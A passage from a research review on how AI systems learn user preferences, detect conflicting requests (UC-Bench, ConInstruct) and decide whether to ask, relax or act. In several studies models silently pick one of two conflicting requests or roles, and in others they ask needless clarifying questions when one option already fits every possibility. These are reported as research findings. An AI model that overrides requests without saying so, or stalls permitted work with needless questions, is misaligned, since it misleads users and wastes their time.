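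| Comparison of dimensions | Do low fees matter more to you than low risk? | Applies the same model to the importance of the two dimensions |
| Rule | Is there a level of risk you would never accept? | Stores the rule and penalises weights that break it |
| Free text | What are you hoping for from your investments? | Has a language model score the reply on every dimension |

Claude Opus 4.7 gives free text a positive or negative score on each dimension. "I love volatility", for instance, counts towards higher risk tolerance. GUIDE limits how much one remark can change the probabilities, then adds the remark's score to the evidence from choices. This addresses a limitation of OPEN's study, where open-ended answers could not be added to the statistical model.

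GUIDE measures a question's information gain by how much it would reduce uncertainty about how the person would rank the portfolios. A question that would sharpen the weights without changing the ranking scores zero, which ties the calculation more closely to the decision. Different kinds of question are hard to compare on this scale because some have large predicted gains that they seldom achieve. GUIDE therefore keeps a running score for each kind and halves it whenever a question of that kind fails to reduce uncertainty noticeably.

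GUIDE keeps stated rules in a list separate from the weights. A hard rule, such as "nothing above 40% risk", removes every portfolio that breaks it from the final recommendation. A soft rule makes weights that conflict with it less probable, by an amount that depends on GUIDE's confidence in the rule and the size of the violation. If the confidence is 0.8 and a sampled set of weights has a violation of 0.5, the log-weight of that set falls by 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it keeps 45% of its influence. Rules can also be conditional, as in "if fees are high, I need higher returns".

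Keeping rules and weights apart lets GUIDE detect when they disagree. It looks for a portfolio that the weights rank highly but that breaks a stated rule, and can then ask whether the rule is absolute or only a tendency, and where the limit lies. If the renter's choices kept putting a flat over a bookshop at the top of the list, despite her rule against living above a shop, a system like GUIDE could ask whether she meant all shops. Asking is much better than averaging the two reports, and of the systems in this section, GUIDE comes closest to asking about a contradiction directly.

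But if a person's choices repeatedly break a hard rule, GUIDE makes the rule soft without asking. Tiwari and colleagues do this so that one misunderstood rule doesn't dominate the recommendation, which is sensible if the person phrased the rule badly. An investor who has ruled out tobacco companies but keeps being drawn to their returns, though, may want help keeping the rule. Trusting the choices over the stated rule is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and nothing in the person's answers supports it.

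GUIDE would also struggle with the renter's working days. It looks for possible conditions in patterns among the available options, and no flat has "working from home" as a feature. She would probably have to bring it up herself.

### GUIDE's portfolio experiments

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on a catalogue of 75 portfolios with five simulated investors, including an aggressive young investor, a cautious retiree and one who cared about sustainability. Each investor had hidden weights that determined their best portfolio. Claude Sonnet 5 played the investors and described their preferences in ordinary language without revealing the weights. Every method had 15 turns with each investor, and the researchers repeated this 50 times.

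The table shows average regret for OPEN and three versions of GUIDE. Regret is the utility of the investor's best portfolio minus that of the recommended one, so zero is perfect. The simplest version of GUIDE asks only for choices, doesn't use survey data on real investors and can't add dimensions. The second uses the survey data and starts with a phase that looks for new dimensions, but after that it asks only for choices.

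| Turn | OPEN | Simplest GUIDE | GUIDE with choices only after the first phase | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.442 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.269 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.233 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The full system did best over the first five turns, but most of its lead came from the first phase. The extra kinds of question lowered regret only from 0.042 to 0.038 at turn 5. Adding the survey data to the simplest version left first-turn regret almost unchanged (0.444 with the data, 0.442 without), although Tiwari and colleagues also credit that data. The improvement appeared when GUIDE could also look for new dimensions.

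After turn 5 the full system got worse. By turn 15 its regret had doubled, making it three times that of the version that asked only for choices and no better than that of the simplest version. The researchers think that late in a conversation, a type of question GUIDE hasn't used recently can look informative but disturb weights that were already about right. They suggest stopping early. GUIDE normally stops once its ranking has settled, but the experiment continued past that point to give every method the same number of turns.

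Stopping early avoids the decline in GUIDE's recommendations without fixing its cause. If GUIDE's formulas described the investors' answers correctly and it calculated the update accurately, more answers should not make its recommendations worse on average. The late questions are therefore probably introducing errors. GUIDE may overestimate how much a sentence or a rule reveals, or its sample of 200 sets of weights may be too small for an accurate update.

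The comparison with OPEN is not very fair either, because OPEN ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model than the one GUIDE used, and its yes-or-no features can't distinguish a portfolio with moderate risk from one with slightly more. The comparisons between versions of GUIDE are more informative.

All the investors were simulated, and their utilities were sums of weighted features, as GUIDE assumes. Their preferences were fixed, so they could contradict themselves only if Claude Sonnet 5 described those preferences badly. GUIDE's most interesting feature for this subject is its question about broken rules, but the experiments don't isolate that question's effect. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

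### Using other people's answers

Another way to ask fewer questions is to learn which preferences tend to go together. If people who want detailed explanations usually want worked examples too, one question can reveal something about both. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the cold-start problem, in which an assistant knows nothing about the user. Its method, CAPE, learns these patterns from complete records of other users' preferences.

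The tasks were medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, and the preferences concerned how the assistant should explain the answer. CAPE asked five questions about preferences from a list of fifteen, although each simulated user cared about only two to four of them. It asked about formal definitions after one user strongly rejected a conversational tone, and about humour after another user wanted one.

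A language model then wrote an explanation for the user, and a judge model scored how well it suited them. A generic explanation scores 0%, and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%. CAPE, whose statistical model has about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8%. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which Bose and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, averaged 68.5%.

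A more informative comparison is with a baseline that asks no questions and assumes everyone has the average user's preferences. This baseline scored between 72% and 82% on the four sets of problems, or about 75.5% overall. CAPE's five questions therefore added about five percentage points, and the trained language model scored below the baseline.

Calculating which questions to ask also made little difference. When CAPE chose which preferences to ask about at random, its judge scores were within about 0.02 points, on a five-point scale, of its scores when it calculated the choice. Calculating the choice saved about one question per user. As Bose and colleagues say, what the system inferred from an answer mattered far more than which question it asked.

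Other experiments have found larger benefits. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to imitate a program that chose questions by expected information gain. In one task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then tried to recommend the user's favourite from 40 unseen films. It succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained on randomly chosen questions. Every combination of preference weights was equally likely, so the model could learn a user's preferences only from that user's answers. The skill didn't carry over to kinds of task the model hadn't trained on.

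The benefit is less certain with real people. In one experiment, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used preferences from crowd workers instead of simulated ones, and none of the methods did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. Disagreement between workers may be part of the reason, because the methods were designed for a single person's preferences.

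### When the assumptions are wrong

Expected information gain is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that it is especially fragile because the same assumptions about how people answer are used both to predict answers and to interpret them. If those assumptions are wrong, the system may choose questions that seem very informative but yield little information.

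OPEN fixes its list of ten features before the conversation begins, so it can leave out one that matters. Suppose the renter feels unsafe on the ground floor, where most of the quiet flats on offer are. A model without a floor feature will learn that she dislikes quiet, and will grow more confident of this with every answer. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines this problem, called misspecification, as a case where no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the real pattern. *BED-LLM* (2025) makes the related criticism that a separate statistical model like OPEN's can work well when the problem is well bounded, but is harder to build when a person might want a very wide range of things.

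A system can sometimes notice that its features are inadequate. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which is about teaching robots, describes methods that check how well the available explanations fit a person's behaviour and flag behaviour that none of them explains. Its own method identifies the features that earlier teaching left unclear and asks about those. Neither approach would necessarily help with the renter's contradictory answers. The assumption that the renter is indifferent fits any sequence of answers to a repeated question fairly well, so nothing would look unexplained.

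A program can assume too much noise or too little. Chajewska and colleagues' program assumed none, so one mistaken answer could permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The program in Li, Chang and Garcia's film task allowed for errors, but the simulated users never made any, so it learned nothing on the 6% of turns when it asked again about a pair the user had already compared. Repeating a question might be useful with a real person, but only if she doesn't simply repeat her first answer from memory.

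*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a partial remedy by changing how strongly the system updates on answers that fit its model badly. The method performed about as well as the standard one when the assumptions were right and tended to do better when they were wrong. But it only limits the damage from a condition missing from the model, and the chatbot still wouldn't know that the renter was thinking about her working week.

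A language model can also introduce errors when it translates between words and numbers. OPEN calculates the best pair of features, but the person responds to example articles that GPT-4 invents. If the example for "science and travel" is about a disaster on an expedition, someone may reject it for reasons unrelated to either feature, and OPEN will lower both weights anyway. Translating words into numbers is even harder. If the renter says she could "live with a bit of noise", the system has to decide how strongly to count that remark compared with a choice between two flats. If she repeats it, GUIDE could count the repetition as new information, because it adds up the evidence from each remark.

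## Noticing when a user contradicts an earlier request: UC-Bench

GUIDE keeps a list of stated rules to check for contradictions, but an ordinary chatbot has only the conversation. It has to notice that a new message contradicts an earlier request before it can ask about the conflict. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) used UC-Bench, a set of 300 conversations, to test how well language models notice these contradictions.

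In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a relaxing weekend trip "for my wife and kids", with quiet places the children can enjoy and no crowded tourist attractions. The user then asks the chatbot to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Neither suits young children, but the user hasn't said the children are staying at home.

### Three kinds of follow-up message

The model's task is to put the user's latest message into one of three categories.

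| Category | Meaning | Possible message about the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible continuation | Fits every earlier request still in force, or starts a separate task | "Can you add a picnic by the lake?" |
| Explicit revision | Changes, replaces or cancels an earlier request | "The kids aren't coming after all, so plan it for two." |
| Implicit conflict | Clashes with an earlier request still in force, with no sign that the user means to replace it | The request for the wine dinner and the jazz show |

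An unexplained change still counts as a revision if the new request directly replaces the old one. If the user first asks for a two-day trip and later for a three-day one, a chatbot that follows these definitions will plan three days without asking, although the user may have forgotten the first number.

Implicit conflicts are harder to spot because at least one of the conflicting requirements is unstated. In the family trip example, both are unstated, so the model has to infer from the mention of children that the activities should suit a family, and from the wine and the late hour that the new activities are for adults.

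### How annotators wrote the conflicts

Wang and colleagues began with 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They filtered these using simple rules and a language model, and kept the 152 that the model rated most suitable for studying conflicts. All 152 involved writing, role-play, coding, text editing, summarising or planning.

Two annotators independently labelled the last message in each conversation. Most messages were compatible with earlier requests and a few were revisions, but the annotators could not reliably identify a single implicit conflict. So they wrote the conflicts themselves by adding a message to a real conversation. The added message had to sound natural, change as little as possible and contain no obvious sign of a revision. Each annotator wrote a version, three other people reviewed both, and at least two of the reviewers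 had to approve a message.

Wang and colleagues did the same with two other collections of chats. The finished benchmark has 127 implicit conflicts, 86 explicit revisions and 87 compatible messages. The conversations average about three exchanges. About two-thirds are in English and the rest are in Chinese.

### What 16 models noticed

In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues tried 16 models on the 100 WildChat conversations, 60 of which ended in an implicit conflict. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and five Chinese developers, and included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

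First, the models simply replied to the user, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the 16 models, judged whether each reply recognised the conflict. On average, the models recognised 19.8% of the conflicts. The best two, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max, each recognised 31.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave the models the three definitions and asked them to classify each message. Average recall, the share of the conflicts that a model labelled correctly, was 25.0%, and Kimi K2.6 did best with 53.3%. With only 60 conflicts, a score of about 30% could be off by 12 percentage points either way, which means that small differences between models tell us little.

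Five of the models identified fewer conflicts when asked to classify requests than they did in their replies. GPT-5.5 recognised 30% of the conflicts in its replies but labelled only 11.7% as conflicts. For example, it may have mentioned in a reply that a late show would be difficult with children but still labelled the request compatible. A low classification score therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the conflict.

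Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because the conversations are so short. GPT-5.5 also did best at remembering users' constraints in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations. In one of its tasks, Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, but it recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. A model has to work out what a requirement rules out as well as remember it.

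Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models often fail to identify the reason for the conflict. Annotators had recorded the reason each time, so the researchers could check whether four models included it in their reasoning. Models often labelled the message compatible when they left the reason out, and were more likely to label it correctly when they included it. But this is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since a model that has already decided the message is compatible has no conflict to explain.

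The family trip example doesn't fit that explanation well. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, noted that the new activities might be less suitable for children. But it interpreted "also add" as extending the plan and suggested that suitable arrangements could accommodate the activities. Wang and colleagues count this as an error, although a friend might well have answered the same way, since parents do hire babysitters on family holidays.

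The test included no Gemini models and no model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Results on a related task suggest that newer models still often fail to infer preferences that users don't state. In *HorizonBench* (2026), some users' preferences had changed after an event in their lives. When that event was the only evidence of the change, GPT-6 Astra identified the new preference 20% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 51%. When the user also stated the change in one sentence, these figures rose to 47% and 63%.

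### Detecting a conflict and telling the user

When two requests openly contradict each other, models usually detect the conflict but often don't mention it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies contradictions within a single instruction, using 100 detailed instructions with added requirements that conflict with the original ones. For example, one instruction requires an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten.

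He and colleagues first asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls with both missed conflicts and false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They then gave models the instructions without asking about conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it told the user about the conflict only 45% of the time. It asked for clarification in 36% of all cases, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

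In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five small and medium-sized models. They told each model to play two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, and gave neither role priority. The models nearly always raised a problem when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but did so only half the time in ordinary answers. They followed just one role in 45% of answers, and 35% of the answers that looked like compromises leaned towards one side.

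| Study | Type of conflict | When asked to look for it | In an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o | Two requirements in one instruction | 84.9% (F1) | At most 2.5% told the user |
| He and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two requirements in one instruction | 87.3% (F1) | 45% told the user |
| Lee and colleagues, five models | Two opposing roles | 96% raised it | 50% mentioned it |
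| Wang and colleagues, 16 models | A new message and an earlier request | 25.0% labelled correctly | 19.8% recognised it |

The rows use different measures, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap between the last two columns is much smaller for UC-Bench. The main problem with open contradictions is that models don't mention conflicts they can detect, whereas most models don't label implicit contradictions as conflicts even when asked.

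Telling models to check for conflicts makes them less likely to stay silent about one, but it also leads them to ask needless questions. When He and colleagues added a prompt telling four models to check for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of the instructions that contained one conflict, up from 1%. It also asked on 40% of the instructions that contained none, and the other three models did so on 22% to 53% of them.

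The assistant's silence matters because users often miss the problem themselves. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants later said they had noticed the fault in only half of the replies that broke a requirement, or 40% if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions. Parents who skim an itinerary may not discover the problem until they arrive at the jazz club with their two children.

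### Training a small model on invented conflicts

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to check each message before a chatbot replies. Real conflicts were too rare to supply the training examples, so they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash invent some with a method they call SynUC. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract the constraints.** The model separates finished tasks from the current one and lists the requirements still in force, both stated and implied. Suppose the user wants an article for parents in plain language.
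2. **Transform one of them.** The model picks a requirement and changes it along one of eight dimensions of communication, such as audience, purpose or tone. The dimensions come from the linguist Dell Hymes. Here, the new requirement might be that the article should suit expert reviewers.
3. **Write the message.** The model hides the new requirement in a natural request. The user asks for quantitative indicators and research hypotheses but never mentions reviewers.
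4. **Verify it.** The model checks that the two requirements clash and that the message conveys the new one. It then extracts the requirements from the finished message again and compares them with everything still in force.

The program saves a few successful and failed attempts for each dimension to guide later ones. It creates explicit revisions in a similar way, except that the user openly states the change. For compatible messages, it uses what real users wrote next.

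Wang and colleagues obtained 2,487 training examples from 2,000 WildChat conversations, including 917 implicit conflicts. Two people checked 100 of the examples and agreed with 93% and 95% of the labels. When the researchers replaced the checks in step 4 with a single check of the finished message, the trained model found 24% of the conflicts in UC-Bench, compared with 84% for the full method.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct labels and gave a bonus for naming the two conflicting requirements. The bonus made little difference to the explanations. Human judges preferred the explanations from the model trained with the bonus in 24% of cases, preferred those from the model trained without it in 20%, and called the rest ties.

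The table compares the trained model with others on all 300 conversations. MultiTurnInstruct is an earlier method for generating conversations with conflicting instructions. Wang and colleagues adapted it to this task.

| Model | Implicit conflicts found | Other messages mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 12.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 20% |
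| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-4B trained with MultiTurnInstruct | 82.7% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-4B trained with SynUC | 84.1% | 21% |

The last column is calculated from the average recall over the three categories. For the SynUC model, that average was 80.7%, so its average recall for compatible messages and revisions was (3 × 80.7 − 84.1) / 2 = 79%, which leaves 21% mislabelled. The model trained with MultiTurnInstruct found almost as many conflicts, so the main advantage of SynUC is that its model mislabels fewer compatible messages and revisions.

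### False alarms and real conversations

Some of the 21% are revisions that the model labelled compatible, or the reverse. The rest are false alarms, in which the model flags a conflict that isn't there. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for false alarms, but even a modest one would be a problem because real conflicts seem to be rare.

Suppose one message in a hundred contains an implicit conflict, which is consistent with finding none in 152 conversations. Suppose also that the model wrongly reports a conflict in 10% of the other messages. In 1,000 messages, the model would find about 8 of the 10 conflicts and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be real. A chatbot that asked a question after every alarm would soon annoy its users. UC-Bench doesn't show this problem because 42% of its messages contain conflicts.

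The trained model may also do worse on real conflicts than on the benchmark. In the training data, real users wrote the compatible messages and a language model wrote the conflicts. UC-Bench has a similar imbalance, since annotators wrote the conflicts but generally left compatible messages as they were. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by recognising which messages were made up. This can't explain the whole result, because the version without the checks in step 4 had the same imbalance and did badly. A better test would use messages from people who had really lost track of what they asked for.

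### Whether the user would see a conflict

Older datasets cover a simpler kind of contradiction, between statements of fact that can't both be true, whereas a user can sincerely want both a family holiday and a night out. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves, like the one that claimed to be a stay-at-home mother and then said it had no children. They paid people to continue more than 17,000 conversations with a message that contradicted an earlier one. The earlier Dialogue NLI dataset covered contradictions about a speaker's persona.

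He and colleagues kept their labels reliable by revising any conflict that was open to interpretation. Their example is an email that must be 150–200 words long and also "brief", which may or may not be a contradiction. Many of UC-Bench's conflicts are closer to this kind because they depend on what a request implies. Many conflicts in what people say about their values are too. The renter who asks for quiet and then for a flat near the bars may be contradicting herself, or she may know of a quiet side street nearby.

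All three reviewers gave the same verdict on 86% to 89% of UC-Bench's messages. This shows that outsiders tend to see the same conflict, but not that the user would see it. The conflicts that annotators wrote can't be checked with a user, because no user sent those messages. Outsiders can also be wrong about what a writer has in mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own reports of their emotions with labels from other people and from language models, and found that neither captured the writers' emotions well. Requests are usually easier to read than emotions, but an implicit conflict depends on what the user left out of the request.

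Even a correct alarm shows only that two preference reports conflict. The user planning the trip may have forgotten about the children when asking for the jazz show, or may have arranged a babysitter for that evening. The children may no longer be coming, which would make the earlier request out of date. Or the user may want both time with the family and time alone with their partner, without having worked out how to fit both into a weekend. UC-Bench gives all these cases the same label, although each calls for a different itinerary.

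A chatbot that doesn't ask has to choose which request to follow. In He and colleagues' experiments, models were more likely to satisfy whichever requirement came later in the instruction. Following the later request would suit the user whose children aren't coming, but not the one who forgot about them. Asking "Which of these two requests did you mean?" would be little better, because a user with a babysitter meant both. "Will the children be with you that evening?" is a better question, because the conflict depends on the answer and the wording doesn't suggest that the user made a mistake.

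## Deciding whether a question is needed: the Ask, Relax, or Act benchmark

Asking whether the children will be there that evening is useful only because the answer would change the itinerary. If the user had added a picnic by the lake instead, the plan would be the same with or without the children, and the chatbot wouldn't need to ask. A system that notices a missing or doubtful preference therefore also has to work out whether it needs to know that preference. Decision theorists have measured this since the 1960s with the value of information, which is how much asking should improve the final decision.

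### What an answer is worth

Suppose the renter's chatbot can recommend one of two flats and estimates a 70% chance that quiet is her priority. The table shows how much each flat would be worth to her.

| | Quiet is her priority (70%) | Quiet is not her priority (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 10 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Flat B | 4 | 9 | 5.5 |

If the chatbot doesn't ask, it should recommend flat A, which is worth 7.9 on average. If it asks and her answer is always right, it will recommend A when quiet is her priority and B when it isn't, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. The question is therefore worth 9.7 − 7.9 = 1.8.

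Now suppose her answer is right only 80% of the time, because she sometimes misreads the question or answers in a passing mood. She says "quiet" 62% of the time, and the chatbot recommends A. The other 38% of the time it recommends B, although there is still a 37% chance that quiet is her priority. The average falls to 8.5, so the question is worth only 0.6, a third of its value when her answers were always right.

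If her answers are right 70% of the time or less, a single question can't improve the recommendation, because flat A is at least as good a bet as B even after she says that quiet is not her priority. A 70% reliable answer still has an expected information gain of 0.1 bits, so a system that chose questions by information gain would assign some value to asking.

Two such questions can be worth more than one. If she is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent, the chatbot could ask twice and switch to B only if both answers point away from quiet. That would be worth 0.5, although the first question alone is worth nothing. A chatbot that looks only one question ahead would miss this. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their system looks one step ahead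 because longer plans take too much computation.

They also prove that, before counting costs, an answer never makes the decision worse on average, because the system can always ignore it. But the proof assumes the system knows how reliable the answers are. If the chatbot believes the renter is right 80% of the time but she is right only 60% of the time, following her answers yields 7.3, which is worse than not asking.

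### Setting the value against the cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language models a rule based on this calculation:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the system's beliefs about the user, and V(b) is the average utility of the best option given those beliefs. An answer y changes the beliefs to b_y. The system asks the highest-value question if its value exceeds c, the penalty for asking. Otherwise it acts.

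The rule makes a system ask more when more is at stake. In one experiment, a correct medical diagnosis earned ten times the reward of a correct animal guess. The system kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a system with a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped. But the estimates of value were imperfect. When Dong and colleagues penalized questions very heavily, the system still asked some and scored −0.96, when it would have scored 0 by asking none.

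The burden a question places on the user is also hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a fifth question probably annoys people more than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users say how many words they are willing to read and write, and penalize messages that exceed that limit.

They also consider having the assistant guess and letting the user object, which takes less effort than asking. If the chatbot shows the renter flat A and she replies that it's too far from work, the recommendation has served the same purpose as a question. In their experiment with ambiguous factual questions, they compared conversations that ended when the assistant answered to ones where a simulated user could correct the answer. Allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections their system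 needed, but increased it for every other method.

Their system also asked fewer questions than two versions that tried only to reduce uncertainty, which asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many with GPT-5.4 mini and were about as accurate. Having a model reason for longer didn't produce the same judgement. When GPT-5.4 mini decided on its own whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low".

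### Acting when one option fits every possibility

A chatbot rarely has good estimates of the probabilities, utilities and costs that these calculations need. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models can follow a simpler rule that uses none of them:

- **Act** if at least one option is acceptable under every remaining possibility.
- **Ask** if each possibility has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them.
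- **Relax** if no option meets the requirements, by proposing the smallest permitted change that would make one available.

For missing preferences, the rule looks like this in symbols:

R = ⋂ Γ(p), taken over every p in Comp(P)

P is what people have said about their preferences, and Comp(P) contains every complete ranking consistent with it. Γ(p) is the set of acceptable options if p is the true ranking. R contains the options that are acceptable under every ranking in Comp(P). If R contains anything, the system should choose from it. If R is empty but every Γ(p) contains something, the system should ask.

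In one task, four people are choosing a flat to share. Each has ranked four flats from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and they have agreed to take the flat whose worst ranking is least bad.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Resident 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst ranking | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

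With all the rankings known, they should take flat 1. Li and colleagues then hide one of Resident 1's comparisons, in two different ways:

- **The order of flats 1 and 3 is unknown.** If Resident 1 prefers flat 1, it moves up to second place in that ranking, but Residents 2 and 4 still rank it third. Its worst ranking is 3 in both cases and no other flat does as well, so the model should choose flat 1 without asking.
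- **The order of flats 1 and 2 is unknown.** If Resident 1 prefers flat 2, flat 1 drops to fourth place and flat 2 becomes the best choice. No flat is best in both cases, so the model should ask Resident 1 to compare them.

These two tasks form a matched pair. Both leave out one comparison by the same person, so a model can't tell them apart just by noticing that something is missing. Other pairs leave it unclear how the group decides, or change the requirements. For example, when the limits are a rent of 10,000 and a commute of 18 minutes, only flat 3 meets both, so the model should choose it. If the rent limit drops to 7,000, no flat qualifies. More information about preferences can't help, so the model should propose raising one of the two limits.

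When one option is best under every possibility, the value of information is zero whatever the probabilities, so both approaches recommend acting. They can disagree when no single option is always best, as with the renter's two flats. The simple rule would have the chatbot ask even if it were 99% sure that she wanted quiet, when a perfect answer would be worth only 0.06. The rule screens out questions that are certainly useless, but the questions it allows may still not be worth the renter's time.

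### What the models got wrong

Li and colleagues used 4,320 prompts in 720 groups of six. Each group contained three matched pairs, one each for preferences, ways of deciding and requirements. The prompts covered four types of problem: assigning objects to people, scheduling meetings, choosing a flat, and stable matching (pairing people from two groups so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners). The correct decisions came from programs that solve these problems exactly, so no language model had to judge the answers.

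| Model | Decisions correct | Pairs correct | Groups of six correct | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 65.0% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

All three models made most of their errors on tasks where they should have acted. Such tasks accounted for 303 of Astra's 321 errors. In one task, a participant hadn't said whether they preferred option T3 or T4. T2 was among the best choices either way, but Claude still asked which they preferred.

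The pair and group scores mostly follow from the two error rates, so they add little separate evidence of unreliability. If Astra's errors were independent, it would get about 85% of pairs and 62% of groups right, close to its actual scores. The pair score is still a useful safeguard, because a model that always asked or always relaxed could get half of the decisions right but none of the pairs.

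Some of the unnecessary questions may come from failing to solve the problem rather than from a habit of asking. Nearly two-thirds of Astra's errors were in assigning objects, where eight people can receive eight objects in 40,320 ways. Its accuracy on those tasks fell from 85% with four people to 77% with eight. A model that can't find the assignment that works in every case may conclude that there isn't one. Astra was right 98% of the time when choosing flats, where there are only a few options to check. But size doesn't explain everything, since Astra's accuracy on stable matching rose from 91% to 96% as the problems grew.

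In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a list of the acceptable options under each possibility, so it only had to check whether any option appeared on every list. Claude was right on 451 of 480 tasks. All 29 errors came from one set of 30 tasks in which several options were on every list, and Claude asked about preferences instead of picking one. So at least some needless questions have a cause other than difficult calculations.

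These prompts point out exactly what is missing, which users seldom do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on planning tasks in which the models had to find the missing facts themselves. In one task, a dispatcher planning rides for two vehicles doesn't mention that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. The models were only slightly better at uncovering facts that mattered (39–52%) than similar facts that didn't (32–41%). Of their first plans, 58–98% were impossible to carry out, compared with 5–28% when they were given all the facts at the start.

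### How the output instructions changed the decisions

A model can make the correct decision and still give a response that isn't useful. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) points out that a model that decides to ask must also find a helpful question, use the reply and stop at the right time. Li and colleagues therefore also checked whether each response contained a valid action, question or change to the requirements. By this stricter measure, Astra's score fell from 92.6% to 50.8%.

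Much of this drop comes from the response format. Astra correctly decided to relax the requirements in all 720 tasks that called for it, but none of these responses passed the check. The checking program required the resulting choice to be in an "action" field, which Astra omitted or left empty every time. Some of the responses the researchers inspected put the choice in a different field. The prompt had described the fields only loosely, with phrases such as "relaxed solution concept when applicable". The program also rejected about three-quarters of the questions Astra asked in tasks that called for one.

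Li and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions by giving the models 2,160 of the tasks in three versions. The first used the original prompt. The second stated what each field should contain, and the third also included a request for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible ranking.

| Model | Measure | Original prompt | Fields spelled out | Fields and evidence |
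|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Decision correct | 92.6% | 94.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Whole response correct | 50.8% | 94.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Decision correct | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole response correct | 50.8% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Decision correct | 85.7% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Whole response correct | 32.2% | 87.1% | 91.8% |

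Spelling out the fields nearly closed the gap between the two measures, so the original low scores are weak evidence about whether models can formulate a question or a valid change. The improvement in the decisions is more surprising, because the facts and the rule stayed the same. The request for evidence probably helped because a model that has written down the best option under each ranking can compare those options with little further reasoning. Spelling out the fields may also have shown models what a good question includes, such as the name of one person and two options.

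The effect was larger on a separate set of pairs, which Li and colleagues matched more closely so that superficial clues couldn't reveal the answer. Astra got both decisions right in 44% of the pairs about missing preferences with the original prompt, and in 98% with the fields spelled out. A developer who had tried only the first prompt might have concluded that Astra can't tell which missing preferences matter.

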